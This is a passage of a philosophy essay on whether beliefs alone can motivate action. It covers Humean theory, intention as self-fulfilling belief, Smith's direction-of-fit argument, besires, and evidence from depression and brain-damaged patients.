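The carbon-copy and lucky-pump examples are good reasons to give up the claim that agents always know what they are intentionally doing. But the man making copies knows that he is writing, and the man at the pump knows that he is pumping. Anscombe says that people can be wrong about the "more immediate descriptions" of what they are doing only in rare cases.

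### Intention as a belief that makes itself true

People usually express an intention as a plain statement about the future, such as "I'm going to the concert", and it sounds odd to add "but I might not go". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both facts are easy to explain if a person who intends to do something believes she will do it. The philosophers David Velleman and Kieran Setiya go further and treat an intention as a kind of belief.

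On their view, deciding to go to the concert means coming to believe that I will go. I don't need evidence before I form this belief, because forming it helps to make it true. This would explain how people can know what they are going to do without observing themselves, and it lets practical knowledge be a kind of true belief like any other.

Not every self-fulfilling belief is an intention, though. The nervous tennis player from the first section can bring about the double fault he expects without intending it. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman therefore adds that the agent forms the belief because she wants it to come true, and that she understands it this way.

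Velleman still has to explain how believing that I will go to a concert leads me to go. He appeals to a standing desire to understand what one is doing. In his example, a man walking up Fifth Avenue suddenly realises that he has no idea why he is walking there. He stops, and does not set off again until he remembers. Velleman thinks people have this desire nearly all the time. Once I expect to go to the concert, I will understand what I am doing if I go, but I would be puzzled if I wandered off to the park. The desire for self-understanding therefore gives me a motive to go, in addition to any others I have.

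For Velleman, an intention is a belief that moves a person only with the help of desires. Someone without the desire for self-understanding could expect to go to the concert, stay at home, and note that she had been wrong. Setiya does without this extra desire and describes the belief in an intention as "desire-like", meaning that it motivates the person who has it. If there are such beliefs, they are besires, and a Humean will ask why we should call them beliefs at all. Some theories of the brain, discussed in a later section, also give predictions the motivating role of desires.

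Davidson denies that intentions are beliefs. He argues that "I intend to go, but I may not be there" is not a contradiction, since the speaker may think he could be in jail by then. His stronger argument is that reasons for intending to do something differ from reasons for believing that one will do it. Suppose a sailor sees a squall coming and intends to take in some of the mainsail so that the boat won't capsize. The squall and the danger of capsizing are his reasons for intending to do this, but by themselves they are not evidence that he will. To predict that he will, an observer would also need to know that he has noticed the squall and would rather stay afloat.

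A defender of Velleman can answer that the evidence comes from the belief itself, since the sailor can tell that he will shorten sail if he comes to believe he will. Davidson would not accept this, because he thinks how a person arrives at a belief is irrelevant to what counts as a reason for it.

Bratman objects that people can intend to do something without believing that they will do it. In his 1987 book on intention, he imagines that he intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but knows that he is absent-minded and tends to go into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bicycle. If he thinks about it, he has no opinion on whether he will stop, but he still intends to. He could tie a string round his finger to make the intention more reliable, and he would have no reason to do that unless he already had the intention.

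Bratman later raised another difficulty, about what is wrong with intending an end but not the means. Suppose a woman intends to bake a cake tonight and knows that she will have to buy eggs. She wrongly thinks she has already decided to buy them, so she believes that she will. But she doesn't intend to buy them, and she may well walk past the shop. If intentions were just beliefs, we would expect her failure to be a conflict among her beliefs, but her beliefs are consistent. Velleman could reply that her belief about the eggs is not of the self-fulfilling kind. That seems right, but it means that something other than consistency in belief requires her to intend the means.

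### Knowledge that involves intention

Velleman and Setiya treat intention as a kind of belief, partly because philosophers usually assume that knowledge always involves belief. In *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, Campbell rejects this assumption and argues that practical knowledge involves intention the way speculative knowledge involves belief.

Her example is a woman who is drinking her coffee and slopping some over the side of the cup. She may know that she is doing both. If each piece of knowledge were simply a belief, Campbell argues, we would need a further explanation of why only her knowledge of the drinking is "the cause of what it understands". If her knowledge of the drinking involves an intention, the difference is easy to explain, because she intends to drink the coffee but not to slop it. This also explains Theophrastus's remark. If she picks up someone else's cup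 by mistake, her action has failed to match her intention, so she puts the cup down and reaches for her own.

To explain how there can be knowledge without belief, Campbell uses the philosopher John Hyman's account of knowledge as an ability. According to Hyman, to know a fact is to be able to have that fact as one's reason for doing, believing or feeling something. Someone who knows that pangolins are endangered can give money to a wildlife charity because pangolins are endangered. Campbell suggests that a belief gives her this ability, and that an intention can give it instead when the fact is about her own intentional action. If a man is checking his wallet because he is going to the bar, his reason is the fact that he is going there, and he can have that fact as his reason because he intends to go.

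Campbell tests this by looking at what people say when they turn out not to have known. A woman who learns that pangolins are thriving will say "I thought they were endangered". Another woman sets off to buy a friend a drink, but meets her own housemate, gets talking and absent-mindedly walks home with her. When the friend rings to ask where she is, she will say "Sorry, I meant to go", not "I thought I was going to the bar, the evidence seemed to point that way". She is left with an intention, rather than the belief that remains when speculative knowledge fails.

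The test is suggestive, but people apologise partly because they have let someone down, and "I meant to" is a better apology than a report of one's beliefs. If the friend had asked why she said she was going, "I thought I was" would be a natural answer. Campbell also admits that she has not fully explained how an intention enables someone to use a fact as a reason. Still, her proposal avoids Bratman's objections because it does not equate intention with belief.

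It also makes Anscombe's practical knowledge less of a threat to Hume than it first appears. If practical knowledge leads to action because it involves an intention, and anyone who intends to do something wants to do it, then a Humean can accept that such knowledge leads the shopper to go back for the butter, but will add that it can do so only because the shopper wants butter.

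## The Humean argument: why belief needs desire

Humeans think the shopper could know that he had picked up margarine and still carry it to the till, unless he wanted butter. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". He also argued that reason can never oppose a passion, a word he used for desires as well as emotions. He gave two arguments, one about what reasoning can discover and the other about what a passion is.

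### What reasoning discovers

According to Hume, people reason either about relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or about causes and effects, which they learn from experience.

Hume says mathematics can't move anyone by itself, because it deals with ideas, while actions take place among real things. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Arithmetic affects what he does only by helping him work out what a payment of a certain size would achieve, which is a matter of cause and effect.

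Someone who expects an object to cause her pain feels an aversion to it, and the aversion spreads to whatever she thinks will bring the object about. A woman who dreads toothache may start avoiding sugar once she learns that it rots teeth. If she then learned that it didn't, she would go back to eating it. Her reasoning directs the aversion, but the aversion comes from the prospect of pain. Hume adds that knowing one thing causes another cannot concern us if we are indifferent to both. A woman who didn't mind toothache or losing her teeth could learn the same fact about sugar and keep eating it.

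Hume infers that reason cannot hold a passion back either. Only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse, and anything able to supply a contrary impulse could also move a person by itself. He has already argued that reason cannot move anyone by itself, so he concludes that reason must be "the slave of the passions".

Hume thinks that when people seem to master their appetites by reason, they are moved by calm passions. The love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for good cause so little feeling that people mistake them for reason. When we admire someone's strength of mind, he thinks, we are admiring how her calm passions prevail over her violent ones. He would say that Aristotle's woman who turns down the wine has a calm desire to stay sober.

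Calm passions make the theory hard to test, because Hume admits that people know them more by their effects than by any feeling. If someone acts and reports no desire, a Humean can always suppose that she had a calm one. But a desire that explains one action should affect others too. If the woman wants to stay sober, she will probably also refuse the brandy, and she may go home early if her friends keep filling her glass.

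A more serious difficulty is that Hume considers only two kinds of reasoning. Someone who thinks reason can also discover that an action is good will say that Hume has left out the discovery most likely to move us. The next section examines this possibility.

### Passions and truth

Hume's second argument is that a passion does not represent anything. He calls it an "original existence", meaning that it is not a copy of anything else. He says that being angry no more refers to another object than being thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall. A thought is false when it fails to match what it represents, so a passion, which represents nothing, cannot be false, and reason cannot contradict it.

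Hume concludes that a man is not being unreasonable if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, or if he would choose his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness.

Hume allows that people can, with some justification, call a passion unreasonable in two cases. The passion may depend on a false belief that something exists, as when a child is afraid of a monster under the bed. Or a person may choose means that will not achieve what she wants. In both cases, he says, the mistake is in the judgement and not in the passion. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops longing for it once he is convinced that it isn't.

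This argument has two weaknesses. First, most passions seem to be about something. People are angry at someone for something, and the shopper's desire is for butter. If desires, like a person's height, were not about anything, it would be hard to see why learning how a fruit tastes should end a desire for it.

The argument also does not show that beliefs cannot cause passions. A headache represents nothing, but a loud noise can still cause one. In the same way, a belief might cause a passion that it could neither contradict nor support. Hume therefore needs his first argument to show that beliefs do not motivate by themselves.

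### Whether Hume meant reasoning or belief

Readers of Hume disagree about whether he denies motive force only to reasoning or to beliefs as well. His claim is about "reason alone", and he describes reason as discovering connections between things. But he also says that aversion arises from "the prospect of pain or pleasure", and someone who foresees pain presumably believes that something will hurt.

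On the narrower interpretation, Hume denies only that the activity of reasoning, such as working out which stoves are hot, can move a child. Her belief that the stove will burn her could still directly give her an aversion to it. On the wider interpretation, the belief moves her only because she already dislikes pain. Hume's list of calm passions includes a general "aversion to evil", which gives some support to this interpretation if "evil" covers pain.

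If the narrower interpretation is correct, a creature could start with no desires and acquire its first one from a belief about what will hurt, whereas under the wider interpretation it would need at least one desire from the start.

Modern Humeans accept the wider claim, and many have strengthened it. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, observes that philosophers moved from saying that belief is not enough for action to saying that action requires desire. The second claim does not follow from the first. The gatekeeper with two identical gates needs something besides her beliefs to set off for the left-hand one, but it might be her intention to open that gate rather than a desire.

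### A reason as a pair

In 1963 Donald Davidson gave the Humean view its standard modern form. He held that a person's primary reason for an action consists of a "pro-attitude" and a suitably related belief (Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). A pro-attitude is any favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, from a passing urge to a sense of duty. The shopper has a pro-attitude towards getting butter and believes he can get some by going back to the shelf.

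Davidson also argued that such a pair must cause the action it explains. His main reason, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, is that people often have several reasons for doing something but act on only one. A man who visits his rich aunt may be fond of her and also hope to inherit her house, and either reason would make sense of the visit. If he went because he was fond of her, Davidson would say that his fondness caused the visit and his hope of inheriting did not.

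Holton adds that the desire and belief have to cause the action in the right way. Suppose a waiter wants to drop a tray on a rude customer and believes that he need only loosen his grip. The thought might unnerve him so much that his hands shake and the tray falls. His desire and belief have caused what he wanted, but he did not drop the tray on purpose.

On Davidson's account, a reason for acting consists of a pro-attitude and a belief, but the account doesn't explain why the pro-attitude couldn't itself be a belief. The philosopher Michael Smith tried to show that it couldn't.

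### Smith's argument from direction of fit

Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) is about what moves a person, not what would justify her action. Holton illustrates the difference with someone standing on another person's foot. He has a good reason to get off, which philosophers call a normative reason. His motivating reason for staying is that he wants to hurt the other person and believes that this hurts. A Humean about motivation can therefore accept that there is a reason for him to move even if he has no desire to.

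Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, quotes the claim that Smith set out to defend. A motivating reason to do one thing, φ, consists of a desire to do something, ψ, and a belief that by doing φ one would do ψ. For the shopper, φ is going back to the shelf and ψ is getting butter. Smith's argument that the desire is necessary runs as follows:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
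2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire something.

He concludes that anyone with a motivating reason has a desire.

The notion of fit comes from Anscombe's example of a shopping list. *Direction of Fit* (Schueler 2013) explains that some philosophers hoped to use it to support Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. To do so, they needed to define "fit" without a metaphor. Smith proposed a definition based on what happens to a mental state when a person perceives that things are not as the state represents them.

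In the version Bromwich quotes, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that not p, whereas a desire that p tends to endure and disposes her to bring p about. For example, if a woman believes there is butter in the fridge but opens it and finds none, she stops believing it. If she wants there to be butter, she goes on wanting it and may go to the shop.

The first premise is the least controversial of the three, though Holton mentions a man who compulsively switches on every radio he finds and gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. Many people would hesitate to say that he wants the radios on. Smith could reply that the man isn't acting intentionally and so has no motivating reason, but the man knows what he is doing and looks for the switch, so this is debatable. It seems simpler to say that he does want the radios on, in the broad sense of desire that Humeans use.

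### What it is to perceive that not p

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that the word "perceive" in the definition creates a dilemma. Ordinarily, someone who perceives that the road is wet believes that it is wet, so a definition of belief that relied on perception in this sense would be circular.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith instead used the phrase "a perception with the content that not p". A person can have such a perception without believing that not p, because she may take it to be an illusion. But then the perception may not affect her beliefs at all. Sobel and Copp give the example of the puddles that seem to lie on a hot, dry road. An experienced driver sees them and isn't at all tempted to stop believing that the road is dry.

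Sobel and Copp reject the suggestion that the driver must regard the perception as evidence, because regarding something as evidence already means having a belief about it.

They also consider leaving the second state completely unspecified, so that the first state must be a belief if any state with the content that not p tends to drive it out. But a new desire not to visit Paris may drive out an intention to visit it, and an intention is not obviously a belief. Someone may also become so contented with never having seen Paris that she no longer wants to see it, so a desire could also pass this test for belief.

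A defender of Smith can reply that he did not need a definition. Sobel and Copp quote Lloyd Humberstone, who thought circularity was not the real worry because Smith was clearly not offering an analysis of belief. Sobel and Copp disagree, since Smith says he wants to explain what a desire is. But even a circular statement can describe a real difference between belief and desire. When the woman comes to believe the fridge contains no butter, she can no longer sensibly believe that it does, though she can still want it to.

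This reply works best for people, because we already have a fair idea of which of their states are beliefs. It would not help the inspector in the first section, who opened a machine of unknown purpose. To apply the circular version, she would first have to know which of the machine's states were beliefs, which is what she was trying to find out.

### Stubborn beliefs and fickle desires

Some beliefs persist despite contrary appearances. Sobel and Copp describe Nicole, who remains sure that God exists even though she admits that the evil in the world makes it look as if God doesn't. They also describe Jim, who is sure that 2 + 2 = 4 and would not let any appearance change his mind. On Smith's definition, it seems that these convictions might not count as beliefs.

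In *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Law (2007) considers the reply that Smith's claim is only about what beliefs tend to do. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it fails to dissolve because the water is already saturated. Similarly, Nicole's belief might tend to disappear even though her faith prevents it from doing so.

Law thinks illusions defeat this reply. Suppose a teacher draws two parallel lines of the same length on a blackboard, measures them, and sees that they look equal. He then adds short angled lines at the ends to produce the Müller-Lyer illusion, and one line now looks longer than the other. He still believes the lines are equal, and this belief shows no tendency to give way.

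Smith could point out that the teacher would give up his belief if he measured the lines again and got different lengths. But the teacher would do so only because he trusts his ruler more than his eyes. If the definition has to mention what he trusts, it is circular again.

Other counterexamples concern desires that do not last. Law cites the economist Amartya Sen, who found that women in India rated their health more highly than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. Sen suggested that the women had grown content with poor health because they knew health care was less available to them. Law interprets this to mean that their desire for good care disappeared when they saw they would not get it.

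The example is less damaging to Smith than it looks. The women perceived that good care was out of their reach, not merely that they lacked it. A desire can survive when someone learns that it is unsatisfied, but still fade when there is no hope of satisfying it. Aristotle similarly said that an object of desire can start an animal moving only if action could bring it about.

Sobel and Copp's football supporter is harder to explain away. Sue wants the San Francisco 49ers to win, but only while they are winning. Seeing that they are losing is enough to end her desire, just as it would end a belief that they were winning. We might say that she really wants to support the winning side, but she can satisfy that desire only by wanting a particular team to win.

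Some desires persist but do not dispose anyone to act. A man may wish he had never sold his grandmother's piano. He can keep wishing this while knowing that he sold it, but nothing he does can change the fact that he did.

Smith suggested that a desire might also show itself in a willingness to buy a ticket in a lottery whose prize is the desired thing. This helps with a farmer who wants rain, because he can't make it rain but would buy a ticket if he thought the prize was rain. Sobel and Copp reply that some things cannot be prizes. Sue wants her team to beat its opponents, and awarding the team a win would not give her that. The suggestion also fails for the man with the piano, because he knows that no lottery can change the past.

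A Humean can accept that such wishes exist and never motivate anyone, because her claim that every motivation involves a desire does not imply that every desire motivates. But if she accepts this, she can no longer say that a desire, by definition, disposes a person to bring something about.

### What beliefs and desires ought to do

Some philosophers try to avoid these counterexamples by describing what beliefs and desires ought to do. Nicole's belief may not change in response to evidence, but perhaps it should. Sobel and Copp, and also Law, quote the philosopher Mark Platts's well-known formula that beliefs should change to fit the world, whereas "the world, crudely, should be changed to fit with our desires".

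The second half of the formula is odd if we take it literally. The man at Anscombe's pump may want to poison the household, but nobody else has to think the world ought to fit his desire. According to Kissine (2007), the philosopher John Searle put the idea in terms of responsibility. If a belief doesn't fit the world, the believer is at fault, whereas an unfulfilled desire is the world's fault, at least from the point of view of the person who has it. So if the poisoning fails, the man can fault the world, but nobody else has to agree with him.

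Sobel and Copp object that the reason we should hold beliefs to the facts is that beliefs can be true or false, while desires can only be satisfied or unsatisfied. To apply the rule, we must already know which states can be true, and the rule was supposed to explain this. They also think the rule gets the order of explanation wrong. They say different standards apply to beliefs and desires because the two already differ, just as murder is wrong because of what a murderer does. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) nevertheless defends a normative account, after arguing that Humberstone's analysis has a problem similar to the one in Smith's.

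Even if a normative account succeeds, it may not help the Humean, because one state could be subject to two standards. Law imagines offering someone a large sum of money to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall. If she manages to believe it, the evidence gives her a reason to drop the belief and the money gives her a reason to keep it. In one sense she ought to drop it and in another she ought to keep it, without contradiction.

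Law's example shows that reasons of different kinds can apply to a single state, but it does not give us a belief that is also a desire. The money gives the believer a reason to keep believing that there are pixies on the wall, but no reason to put pixies there.

### Whether one state could be both

Smith's third premise rules out a belief that is also a state the world must fit. He argues that such a state, a "besire," would be incoherent. If someone with a besire that p perceived that not p, the besire would have to tend to disappear, because it is a belief, and also tend to endure, because it is a desire.

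Bromwich accepts that this would be incoherent if the belief and the desire had the same content, but she points out that they need not. A belief that p might disappear when its holder perceives that not p and, while it lasts, dispose its holder to bring about something else, q. Suppose a man believes that his building is on fire. He will stop believing it if he finds out that it isn't. Until then, the belief might dispose him to leave, without disposing him to set the building on fire. Holton makes the same point about the belief that racism is wrong. Someone who holds it may want less racism, but she does not want to make racism wrong, since she thinks it already is.

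This answers the charge of incoherence well. It leaves open whether the man's belief alone disposes him to leave, or does so only together with a desire to stay alive.

Bromwich argues that beliefs have such dispositions of their own. She imagines Margot, who supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. When a colleague asks whether she knew this, Margot shakes her head, although she has no wish to deceive anyone. She later says that she had not realised any marine turtles were at risk, and she feels no surprise when an article contradicts her supposed belief. It is hard to see in what sense she believes it. Bromwich concludes that a belief must include some tendency to act, think, feel and expect things as if it were true.

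A Humean can agree that beliefs have these effects in ordinary people but argue that the behaviour also depends on a desire. If Margot wanted to mislead her colleague, she could shake her head while still believing that the turtles were endangered. If she wanted to be left alone, she might not answer. Her belief seems to lead her to nod only if she also wants to answer truthfully. Her lack of surprise is better evidence for Bromwich, because expecting something does not seem to require wanting anything. But expecting to read that turtles are endangered is not a motive to help them.

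The third premise also excludes hopes, wishes and intentions, which are not beliefs but are not obviously desires either. Holton reports that Smith was willing to replace "desire" with Davidson's "pro-attitude", which covers them all. But a term that broad could make the argument trivial, just as a very broad sense of "desire" would, because a belief that got someone to act would count as a pro-attitude too. Holton thinks Smith meant something more substantial, since Smith argued against besires when he could have called them desires. Smith then has to show that intentions share the special features of desires. Holton doubts they do, because people control their intentions in a way that they don't control their desires.

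Smith also needs "the world must fit" to mean the same thing in his second and third premises, and none of the available meanings suits both. If it means that the state persists when its holder perceives that not p, the second premise is false, because the man who misses his grandmother's piano is in such a state but does not have the goal of changing the past. If it means that the world ought to change, the second premise is again false, because the poisoner has a goal that the world ought not to fit. If it means that the state disposes its holder to bring something about, the second premise is plausible, but the third premise becomes the claim that every state with this disposition is a desire, which simply denies what the Humean's opponents assert.

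### "Cannot" and "does not"

Sobel and Copp suggest that beliefs and desires differ in many ways, including in how people reason from them. If a woman believes that the shop is open, and that it has butter if it is open, she can conclude that it has butter. She can't conclude this if she merely wants the shop to be open. Beliefs also usually respond to evidence, while desires usually lead people to look for ways to bring about what they want. These are only broad differences, so the cases of Nicole and Sue don't undermine them.

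Humeans can explain a great deal with these differences. Law points out that they can easily explain why someone leaves a building as soon as she believes it is on fire. They accept that the belief regularly leads to the motive, and insist only that a separate desire is also at work. A firefighter with the same belief goes in, and a looter may too, but each of the three wants something different. The shopkeeper and the farmer who read the same river forecast also want different things. Such cases are the best evidence that ordinary factual beliefs do not determine what a person will do.

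The evidence supports the claim that such beliefs do not motivate anyone by themselves. To show that no belief could, a Humean must also show that something in the nature of belief prevents it. Smith hoped that direction of fit would show this. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply in the same journal later that year, argued that he had neither highlighted the central issue nor settled it in the Humeans' favour.

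*What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong* (Arruda 2019) argues that desires motivate because of features they merely happen to have. Defenders of Hume often build their strategy on the assumption that desires motivate because of a feature every desire must have, such as its direction of fit, and that beliefs cannot motivate because they lack it. The wish about the piano helps show why Arruda's view is plausible. It seems to have a desire's direction of fit but moves nobody, so a desire that does move someone must have something more. If that extra feature is not part of what makes a state a desire, Humeans need a new argument that beliefs could not have it too.

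Holton thinks Smith's only remaining argument is that besires explain nothing that separate beliefs and desires can't, so we need not suppose they exist. This is a reasonable argument, but a single action easier to explain with a besire would count against it. It also doesn't show that besires are impossible. Some Humeans accept this and treat their theory as a contingent truth about human psychology that might be false of other possible agents.

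Under the weaker theory, we have to look at how a particular agent works. In a toilet cistern, for example, a float rises and falls with the water and closes the inlet valve when the water is high enough. The float both tracks the water level and shuts off the water, so it may look like a crude besire. A Humean would point out that the arm connecting the float to the valve can be bent. Bending it changes the level at which the water stops, but the float follows the water as accurately as before. One part therefore registers the water level, and another determines how the device responds. We could learn whether the same separation is possible in every agent only by examining them.

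## Can a belief about what is good move its holder?

The keeper's belief that the gate is shut doesn't favour either opening it or leaving it shut, but a belief that she ought to open it seems to favour opening it. People who sincerely say that they ought to do something usually feel at least some inclination to do it. Several philosophers think the belief itself produces this inclination, while Humeans think it comes from a desire, such as the desire to do what is right.

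### Nagel on desires that have reasons

In his 1970 book *The Possibility of Altruism*, Thomas Nagel accepted that anyone who acts intentionally wants to do what she is doing, but he denied that this supports the Humean view. Hunger comes over people, but a hungry man who finds his fridge empty has a reason for wanting to go shopping. Nagel called desires like the desire to shop "motivated".

A Humean can agree so far, because the desire to go shopping comes from an earlier desire for food. Nagel's more important cases concern the future. Suppose a woman with no interest in Italian learns that her employer is sending her to Rome next spring. She realises that she will need the language there, so she signs up for lessons. According to Nagel, recognising that she will have a reason to speak Italian in the spring can be enough to move her now. We can also say that she wants to learn Italian,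 but only because this recognition has moved her.

Bromwich quotes Nagel's conclusion that the desire is a necessary condition for the action, "but only a logically necessary condition". Nagel thinks anyone who is moved to act has a desire to act, but the desire need not be what moved her. Similarly, anyone who gets married acquires a spouse, but acquiring a spouse doesn't cause the wedding.

The Humean will answer that the woman already wanted her future to go well. Without that desire, she could have foreseen a miserable spring and had no inclination to prepare for it. Nagel would say that someone like that does not fully think of the woman who will be in Rome as herself. Both find such a person strange, but Nagel thinks she has failed to understand something, while the Humean thinks she understands her situation and doesn't care.

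### McDowell on seeing what to do

In the late 1970s John McDowell made a similar argument about virtue. Suppose two guests at a party notice a shy man standing alone, and only one of them goes over to talk to him. A Humean would say that the guests have the same beliefs but different desires. McDowell would say that they see the situation differently. The kind guest sees the man's discomfort as a reason to go over, and she doesn't see the amusing conversation she is having as a reason to stay. Her view of the situation fully explains what she does. We can say that she wanted to put the man at ease, but this desire, like the one in Nagel's example, follows from the explanation and adds nothing to it.

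McDowell holds that anyone who fully shared the kind guest's view would also be moved. The difficulty is the guest who says "I know I should go and talk to him" and stays where he is. McDowell replies that this guest's wish to stay clouds his view. That may be true of some people, but if we count every failure to act as a failure to see clearly, no example could show that McDowell is wrong.

The kind guest's view of the situation is the usual candidate for a besire. J. E. J. Altham coined the term in 1986, according to Swartzer's *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression* (2015). Bromwich suggests that the term makes the state sound more mysterious than it is. If Hume's opponents are right, besires are just ordinary moral beliefs. David Lewis argued that equating a desire with a belief about what is good conflicts with standard decision theory. The next section explains his argument.

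Michael Smith, whose argument from direction of fit the previous section discussed, offers a simpler explanation of the kind guest example. Being virtuous includes having certain desires, so a virtuous person who sees that she should help will want to help. Smith adds that if her knowledge and motivation were a single state, she could never lose the motivation and keep the knowledge. He finds that incredible, and his evidence comes from depression. Bromwich replies that Smith only asserts that people can lose the motivation and keep the knowledge.

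### Bromwich on belief and action

McDowell and Nagel have to explain why moral beliefs, or beliefs about one's future, can move people when a belief about the price of butter can't. Bromwich avoids this problem by arguing that every belief can move its holder. She starts from the modest claim that, other things being equal, people believe something only if they would say yes when asked whether it is true.

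In Bromwich's example, David believes that the knives and forks are on the table, and when Carole asks him whether they are, he says "Yes". As with Margot and the turtles, a Humean would say he also needed a desire to answer truthfully, while Bromwich thinks the belief is enough. A desire to give Carole the silent treatment could have stopped him, but it doesn't follow that he needed a desire to answer. If asked, David may say that he wanted to tell the truth. Following Nagel, Bromwich replies that this desire may just be a consequence of his being moved to answer.

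Bromwich considers the two explanations equally good so far. To decide between them, she imagines that David hears the question and says nothing. The Humean could explain his silence by saying he had no desire to answer. Bromwich finds this odd, since most people would look for a reason for the silence. The Humean might reply that people have a standing desire to cooperate in conversation, so silence calls for a special explanation. But a three-year-old with jam on her hands will also say "Yes" when someone asks if it is jam, and Bromwich doubts that a child so young could have such a sophisticated desire.

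A Humean could attribute a simpler desire to the child, such as wanting to please the adult or keep her attention. Answering a question is also different from doing what one believes to be right. A hypocrite who believes he should give to charity may readily say so when asked, yet give nothing. Bromwich's more general claim, that people tend to act as if their beliefs were true, does little to settle whether a belief about what is good can move its holder. In another of her examples, Mary believes there is a fire in the kitchen. She might call the fire brigade, smother the flames with a damp tea towel, or jump up and down screaming, and Bromwich accepts that Mary's other beliefs or desires must determine which she does.

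### Can the Humean always find a desire?

The Humean has explained the woman's Italian lessons by a desire for a good future, the kind guest's behaviour by a desire to help, and the child's answer by a desire to please. If the Humean can name a desire for every action, and the action is the only evidence for that desire, the theory explains nothing. It would be like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it has the power to cause sleep.

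Humeans can reply, as they can about calm passions, that a real desire should affect other actions too. If the woman going to Rome wants her future to go well, she will probably also see her dentist and save for her old age. This is a fair test of whether she has the desire, but it doesn't show that the desire came first, because Nagel would also expect someone who recognises her future reasons to do these things.

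A person who has the belief but no motive to act on it would support the Humean view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes one supposed example, the "amoralist", who seems rational and strong-willed and makes moral judgements but doesn't care about them at all. The amoralist's sincerity is easy to doubt, so philosophers have also looked for people who more clearly mean what they say.

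### What depression shows

In 1979 Michael Stocker pointed out that people who are exhausted, apathetic or in despair may see all the good they could do and still lack the will to do it. Swartzer also describes an example from Alfred Mele, in which a woman named Eve loses her husband and children and becomes severely depressed. She still thinks it is her duty to look after her sick uncle, as she did before, but no longer has any motivation to do it.

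If Eve's case is possible, it refutes the strongest form of motivational internalism, the claim that anyone who judges an act to be right must have some motivation to do it. Smith also concludes from such cases that a moral judgement is never what moves people. He argues that if someone can have the judgement without the motivation, the two must have been separate states all along.

Swartzer argues that this further step also requires assuming that if someone can be in a mental state without being moved, that state can never be the ultimate source of anyone's motivation. The assumption is doubtful. Striking can be what lights a dry match even though it may fail to light a damp one.

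Desires fail the same test. Swartzer quotes Caitlin Davies, who said of her depression in a 2010 television series that it didn't matter how much she wanted to go outside and be with her friends, because she couldn't. Russell Goddard had always hated the idea of electroshock therapy, but he had it so that he would be well enough for his son's wedding. When the day came, he could not get out of bed. He said it broke his heart, so he presumably wanted very much to go. If Eve's case shows that moral judgements never move people, then Goddard's case shows that desires never do either, and the Humean theory is false.

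Swartzer considers several replies the Humean might make. She might say that a desire always motivates, so Goddard had no desire to go to the wedding. But then she would also have to say that he didn't care about his son's happiness, since caring about it would normally motivate a father to go. She might instead say that Goddard did have some motivation, too faint for him to notice. But then Eve may also have some faint motivation to help her uncle.

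Mele suggests that people cannot desire to do what they are convinced they can't do. A jogger who is too tired to try another lap only wishes she could run it. Depressed people may resemble dogs in a 1967 experiment by the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier. After learning that nothing they did would stop a painful shock, the dogs often did not try to escape even when they could. If depression makes people expect to fail, that might explain why Goddard stayed in bed. But it might equally explain why Eve's moral belief doesn't move her, so the Humean gains no advantage.

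Bromwich doubts that depression leaves people's beliefs unchanged. She cites clinical studies in which depressed patients had irrational thoughts and unjustifiably negative views of themselves, their surroundings and their future. Eve might still say that she has a duty to her uncle while no longer believing that her visits would do him any good. Swartzer mentions evidence that depression mainly affects people's motivation to look after themselves and has less effect on their moral motivation, in which case Eve may not be typical.

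These cases make it hard to believe that a moral judgement guarantees motivation. They don't show whether, in a healthy person, the motivation comes from the judgement or from a separate desire.

### Patients with brain damage

Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, who have normal moral beliefs but are not inclined to act on them. She calls them "walking counterexamples" to internalism. Internalists could revise their view to allow exceptions, but she thinks it would then be too weak to be philosophically interesting.

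These patients gave much the same answers to moral questions as other people, and their moral reasoning was unimpaired. But they often behaved in socially inappropriate ways, both in everyday life and in experiments. They reported weaker emotions than other people and had difficulty recognising emotions from faces and voices. In 1990 the neurologist Antonio Damasio and two colleagues measured skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, and found that it hardly changed when such patients simply looked at disturbing pictures.

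Most of this evidence bears on motivation only indirectly. A person who feels little when looking at a photograph of an accident may still be willing to call an ambulance. The most direct test would be to ask patients what they ought to do in a particular situation and then check whether they have any inclination to do it.

Michael Cholbi questions the other half of Roskies's claim, that the patients have the moral beliefs. He suggests that they may only be reasoning hypothetically. Someone can work out that if enslaving people is wrong then so is selling them, without believing that either is wrong. Roskies (2006) replies in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* that this reasoning alone would not let a patient answer the question "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" To answer yes, the patient must also accept that enslaving people is wrong. If Cholbi says the patient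 merely supposes this, he has to explain why a brain injury would turn an old belief into a supposition with the same content.

Cholbi also argues that the patients' conduct and lack of emotion may outweigh what they say. We judge what animals believe entirely by how they behave, so he sees no reason to let a person's words settle what that person believes. Roskies agrees that behaviour is evidence of belief. But if we credit people with a moral belief only when they are motivated to act on it, we have assumed that internalism is true, and no patient could be a counterexample.

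Cholbi also argues from the patients' difficulty in reading other people's minds. If people use the same ability to tell what they themselves believe, the patients' reports of their own moral beliefs may be unreliable. Roskies answers that people can know their own beliefs without being especially good at working out other people's. She also notes that the patients' main difficulty is with recognising emotions.

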